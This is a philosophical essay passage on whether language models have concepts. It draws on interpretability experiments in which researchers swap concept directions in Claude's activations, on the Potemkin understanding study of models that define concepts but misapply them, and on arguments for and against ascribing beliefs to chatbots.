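Multiplying J by the table that converts final activations into token scores gives a direction for each token. Pushing the activations in the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" at some point. Because of the averaging, the direction reflects a general disposition to use the word rather than the effect of one particular text.

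The researchers used these directions to alter a model's activations. When Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" is active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, these swaps produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku and 70 per cent in Sonnet and Opus. Swapping the intermediate idea worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. The model therefore seems to have identified the animal first and worked out the number of legs from that, so the direction for "spider" probably did not already contain the answer "8".

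Another experiment comes closest to testing recombination. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the model while it completed several different sentences. If both countries are reusable parts, the same replacement should give China's capital in one sentence, its language in another and its continent in a third, and it did. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement.

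Claude passed this test about half the time at best, whereas the same test on the planning machine's BOTTLE symbol would succeed every time. Most of the failures occurred where the original word had been only weakly active, especially with number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them with directions that the lens does not find, because the lens only has directions for concepts that a single token can express.

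Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that their method treats the workspace as an unordered collection. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are active together, the lens does not show how the model connects them. This matters for the generality constraint because the lens could give the same list for "the bottle is full and the crate is cracked" and "the bottle is cracked and the crate is full", which contain the same ideas. A model that answers questions about the two sentences correctly must distinguish them somehow, but these experiments don't show how. They give good evidence that the models can use the same parts in many different calculations, but much less evidence about how those parts combine into whole thoughts.

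### Writing Spanish and knowing that it is Spanish

In the same paper, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish that never mentioned the language, and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in its activations while it read a question about the passage. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the exchange. The results were similar for all eight passages.

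Another test used text with lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued the text, it broke the lines in about the right place, and no numbers appeared among the active words. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared among the active words, and the model answered 46. When the researchers swapped the forties for the sixties, the answer changed to 65. The model had information about length in both cases, but in the first that information guided only the line breaks. This is similar to how English speakers sort "r" from "l".

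When the researchers suppressed the ten most active directions at each position, across a wide range of layers, the model could still judge whether a review was favourable and pick out answers from a text. But it could no longer answer questions that required an unstated intermediate step, and it did worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. The suppression harmed its ability to solve arithmetic problems much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

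These experiments suggest that some of a single model's writing depends on representations that also serve other purposes, while some depends on processes that produce the right words without them. A fluent paragraph about assembly lines could come mainly from either, so its fluency is weak evidence of concepts. Gurnee and colleagues call a task automatic if the model can still do it after the suppression, but they cannot yet predict which tasks those will be. They are also Anthropic researchers studying Anthropic's models, though they have released their code, and other researchers can apply the method to open models.

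The results also bear on Shea's more demanding definition of a concept, which includes working memory and control over one's own attention. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, "orange" became the most active word at several layers. Telling models to ignore a subject made it less active than telling them to think about it, but more active than never mentioning it, much as people struggle not to think of a white bear.

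Working memory is harder to compare. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were active at any point. But a transformer has less need to keep things active, because it can look back at its earlier activations for the whole text, which people can't do. Its main limitation is that one pass through the layers allows a limited number of steps. To think for longer, it has to write something down and read it again, while a person can keep thinking silently. Under Shea's demanding definition, the models therefore have part of what human thinkers have. His less demanding definition requires only general-purpose combination, and the France experiment is evidence that the models meet it.

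### Roles without reference

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models probably capture an important part of meaning even if nothing connects their words to the world. They held that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. People can reason about perpetual-motion machines, for example, although none has ever existed. If a model's internal states are related to one another as people's concepts are, they may share much of the meaning of those concepts.

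One objection is that the relations a model learns from text are statistical rather than inferential. "Filler" and "capper" often occur together, but we can't infer anything about one from the other. "Open" and "closed" occur in nearly the same sentences, so a similarity measure based on word use might place them close together, although a bottle can't be both. On Brandom's view of concepts, understanding either word includes treating "open" as ruling out "closed", and closeness doesn't capture this.

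The objection is right about closeness, but a model's states can also be related by what they cause. In the spider experiment, the state for "spider" led to "8" and the state for "ant" led to "6". Spiders and ants are similar animals that appear in similar texts, so the difference between the answers is closer to an inference than to an association. The model may still have recalled the number of legs from memory, but most people do that too. The experiment doesn't test whether the model treats such a conclusion as one it has to give up if the animal turns out not to be a spider. Brandom's account requires that kind of commitment, which one correct step in a calculation does not establish.

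### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Someone who has a concept should be able to use it as well as define it. In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested both abilities in seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek's V3 and R1, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They asked the models to define each concept, then to decide whether something was an example of it, produce an example, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

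The models gave correct definitions about 94 per cent of the time, but they often made errors when using the concepts they had correctly defined. Errors were scored on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means doing no better than chance. After correct definitions, the models scored 0.55 on recognising examples and 0.40 each on producing and editing them. In one case, GPT-4o explained that an ABAB poem rhymes alternate lines, filled a gap in such a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

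Mancoridis and colleagues named this pattern Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, which a few well-chosen questions can rule out. If a model can answer the same questions and still go wrong in ways no person would, its exam results are weaker evidence of understanding.

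Misapplying a concept does not prove that someone lacks it. Burge's patient thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, but he still has the concept of arthritis. His mistake comes from a false belief about what arthritis is, and he would presumably stop making that mistake if he could define the disease correctly. The models produced the right definition and made the mistake anyway, like an operator who explains that the bottleneck of a line is its slowest station and then points to the fastest.

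Two explanations are likely. The models may have had the concept but failed to apply it because the tasks made other demands on them, or they may have produced definitions and examples by separate processes that were not properly connected. The rhyming case gives some support to the second explanation, because GPT-4o could recognise its own mistake. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so the error rates are weak evidence about newer systems. Researchers could still use the method to test whether a newer model's definitions and applications agree.

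### From a description to a word

A test in the opposite direction, from description to word, gives a more favourable result. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Meta's Llama 3 70B as a reverse dictionary, giving it descriptions of everyday objects and asking for their names. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" should produce "moon", and so should a description of a round, glowing object in the night sky. The model gave the exact word 79.5 per cent of the time with one worked example in the prompt, and 89.5 per cent of the time with 24.

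To check whether the model was just copying associations from its prompt, the researchers included a false example that paired the description being tested with a meaningless label. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples for other objects, the model increasingly ignored the label and gave the right word. It could therefore use the pattern in the other examples to override an exact match, which simply looking up the description in the prompt would not do. The descriptions may still have resembled dictionary entries in the training data, so the result doesn't rule out that memorization helped.

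Xu and colleagues then examined which objects the model represented as similar. The pattern of similarities became more stable as the number of examples grew. Across the 67 open models they compared, those with patterns closer to Llama's tended to do better on a range of language and reasoning tests. Llama's similarities had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of pairs of words, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. When people chose the odd one out of three pictures, Llama's representations predicted their choice 52 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the older method and 33 per cent for guessing.

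These results show that text alone can produce much of the structure in people's judgments about objects. But similarity judgments are evidence about conceptions more than about concepts, since people can share the concept of a bottle and disagree about whether a bottle is more like a vase or a can. A model might also match everyone's similarity judgments and still be unable to use the concept for anything else. The correlation with reasoning tests makes this less likely, but larger size and more training data may improve both similarity judgments and reasoning independently.

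### Features, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three kinds of understanding that a model's parts might together produce. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects the many ways something can appear. It understands the state of the world if it connects its representations of such things into facts and tracks those facts as they change. It has principled understanding if it replaces a collection of separate facts with one rule that covers them.

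Their main example of conceptual understanding is a feature, or direction in the activations, that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to varied descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages, and to pictures of it. It reached its strongest activity only for this bridge, not for bridges in general. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model steered every conversation to the bridge. When asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge itself.

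The reply shows that the feature affects the model's behaviour, but it's odd evidence that the model has the concept of a bridge, because anyone with that concept knows that bridges are not food. Amplifying the feature so strongly probably disrupted the rest of the model's processing. Replacing France with China is better evidence, because each new answer made sense for the question. Beckmann and Queloz also report doubts about sparse autoencoders, the tool researchers used to find the bridge feature. These tools sometimes pick out statistical accidents or split one real feature into several.

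Training rewards a model for a distinction only if the distinction helps it predict text. Beckmann and Queloz compare this with the pragmatist John Dewey's view that the test of an idea is its consequences, except that for a language model the consequences are predictions. A model might therefore have a single feature for two kinds of bottle cap that people write about in the same way, even though using the wrong one would jam a machine.

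Conceptual understanding of an assembly line might be a feature that responds to a bottling plant, a car factory and the hospital kitchen. Understanding the state of the world would include knowing that the filler in a particular plant has stopped. Principled understanding would replace many remembered sequences with the rule that a container must be open while it is being filled. Beckmann and Queloz see a sign that networks can discover rules in models that memorise their training examples, do badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly succeed on nearly all of them. The models often become simpler at the same time, as you would expect if a rule had replaced a list.

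Nobody has yet shown all this for assembly lines in a single model. Beckmann and Queloz think a language model's understanding is radically different from a person's, partly because it can involve several mechanisms working in parallel. They would rather find out how these unfamiliar systems work than settle whether the systems understand.

### Two attempts to explain the evidence away

Deflationism about language models is the view that they have no mental states. It differs from Frances Egan's deflationary account, which concerns representation in people as much as in machines. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski and colleagues examine two of the main arguments for deflationism about language models and find neither conclusive.

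One argument against attributing concepts to language models is that their behaviour is not robust. If a model had an ability, it should succeed at every kind of task for which that ability is enough. Since it fails at some of them, its successes probably have another explanation. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the failures may have another explanation too. Language models were notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry". It then has no direct access to the letters, so the mistake is closer to a failure of perception than of reasoning.

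People also make systematic mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although it was Noah's ark. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models still gave this answer when told that the surgeon was a man. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that in both cases a familiar question triggers a familiar answer too quickly.

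A sceptic can reply that people correct themselves as soon as someone points out the name "Moses", and that the riddle had already made clear that the surgeon was a man. The Potemkin study is stronger evidence for the sceptic than any single riddle, because it found failures across many concepts in models that had just defined them correctly. But we would still have to decide which failures count against having a concept and which show only that a model has it in an unusual form. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but a creature that felt no such discomfort might still have beliefs.

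The other argument is that a model learned to predict text and works by multiplying tables of numbers, so we can explain its behaviour without mentioning reasoning or concepts. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that the two explanations may not compete. We can explain a person's actions by her neurons and also by her beliefs. Predicting the next token after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is itself a reasoning task, so a model could learn to reason by learning to predict.

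They add that "it predicts the next token" is too general to be informative. It is true both of a model that grasps other people's beliefs and of one that only matches patterns in familiar stories, so we can't use it to predict which new stories a model will get right. If we say that the model understands beliefs, we do make such a prediction, and it may turn out to be false.

I think the sceptic's best reply is to replace the general explanation with a specific one, such as the finding that BERT relied on shared words. That explanation did compete with the idea that BERT understood the sentences, and it correctly predicted where BERT would fail. But a sceptic who argues this way has to make the case again for each ability and each model, and can't conclude from the training method alone that no language model has concepts.

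Grzankowski and colleagues concede that a language model's reports of feelings are easy to explain away. People often write about their feelings, so a model trained on their writing would produce such reports whether or not it had any feelings. The same applies to a chatbot's claim that it understands assembly lines. A better test is whether it can find the fault in an unfamiliar line.

Instead of scepticism, they defend a position they call modest inflationism. On this view, we can ascribe mental states that require little, such as beliefs and desires on some accounts, but should be more cautious about ascribing conscious experience. On one such account, a belief is an internal state with the right content and the right effects on behaviour. They argue that a model with such states has real mental states of a basic kind, even if human beliefs involve much more. The model may still lack concepts,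 since a state can have content without having reusable parts, as in the tracking machine. To ascribe concepts, we also need evidence of recombination.

### The whole hog

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the much bolder claim that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, plans and intentions. They set aside whether it is conscious. They think anyone can observe that ChatGPT understands and answers questions such as "What is the capital of France?", and they argue that if you accept this, you should accept the rest. On their view, anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean, and anything that reliably gives right answers knows things and therefore believes them. Answering is also an action, actions have intentions behind them, and intentions involve goals.

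They accuse many sceptics of inferring that a system is just a text predictor because it is a text predictor, a mistake close to the redescription fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. They also point out that children give irrelevant answers and make things up, yet nobody concludes from this that children have no minds.

Their argument is about evidence, not about what a mind consists of, so Searle's Chinese room and Ned Block's conversation machine don't trouble them. If we see Jones standing over a body with a knife, he might be innocent, but that possibility hardly makes us less confident that he is guilty. In the same way, the possibility of fluent conversation without a mind shows only that our evidence might mislead us. A sceptic has to identify a specific feature that minds need and show that ChatGPT lacks it.

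They also argue that people are very good at detecting minds, and would put our success rate well above 99 per cent. We rarely mistake refrigerators for thinkers, or the reverse. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, may have fooled some people, but not for long, whereas millions of people have now talked to ChatGPT at length.

The sceptic can answer that this record comes from a world in which only thinkers could hold a conversation. Harvester ants reliably detect dead nestmates, but they also treat a living ant as dead if someone daubs it with oleic acid. Similarly, language models learn to produce the kind of text that thinkers produce, so they may be fluent without the thinking that usually causes fluency. Cappelen and Dever answer a related worry, that we detect people rather than minds, by pointing out that we readily ascribe minds to fictional creatures with bodies quite unlike ours.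 But those creatures usually talk or act as people do, which suggests that we rely on the same signs that language models have learned to reproduce. The sceptic's explanation is more than a bare possibility like Jones's innocence, because we know that language models were trained on human text and that this training favours such signs.

Someone might instead accept that a chatbot answers questions but deny that it has knowledge or beliefs. Cappelen and Dever call this person an atomist and find the position hard to take seriously. They argue that we treat a student's right answers as evidence of knowledge, so refusing to do the same for a chatbot is special pleading. The Potemkin study gives the atomist a better defence. A student who can define a concept can usually apply it, but this connection was much weaker in the seven models the study tested. If one connection that holds in people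 can fail in a model, we need to test each of the others before inferring from a chatbot's answers that it is an agent with knowledge and beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever think that none of this depends on a model's inner workings, since we know other people's minds without examining their brains. The Spanish passages give us reason to doubt this comparison between models and people. An observer who saw only the model's continuation would have found it fluent and had no reason to suspect that the model would by then have called the language French.
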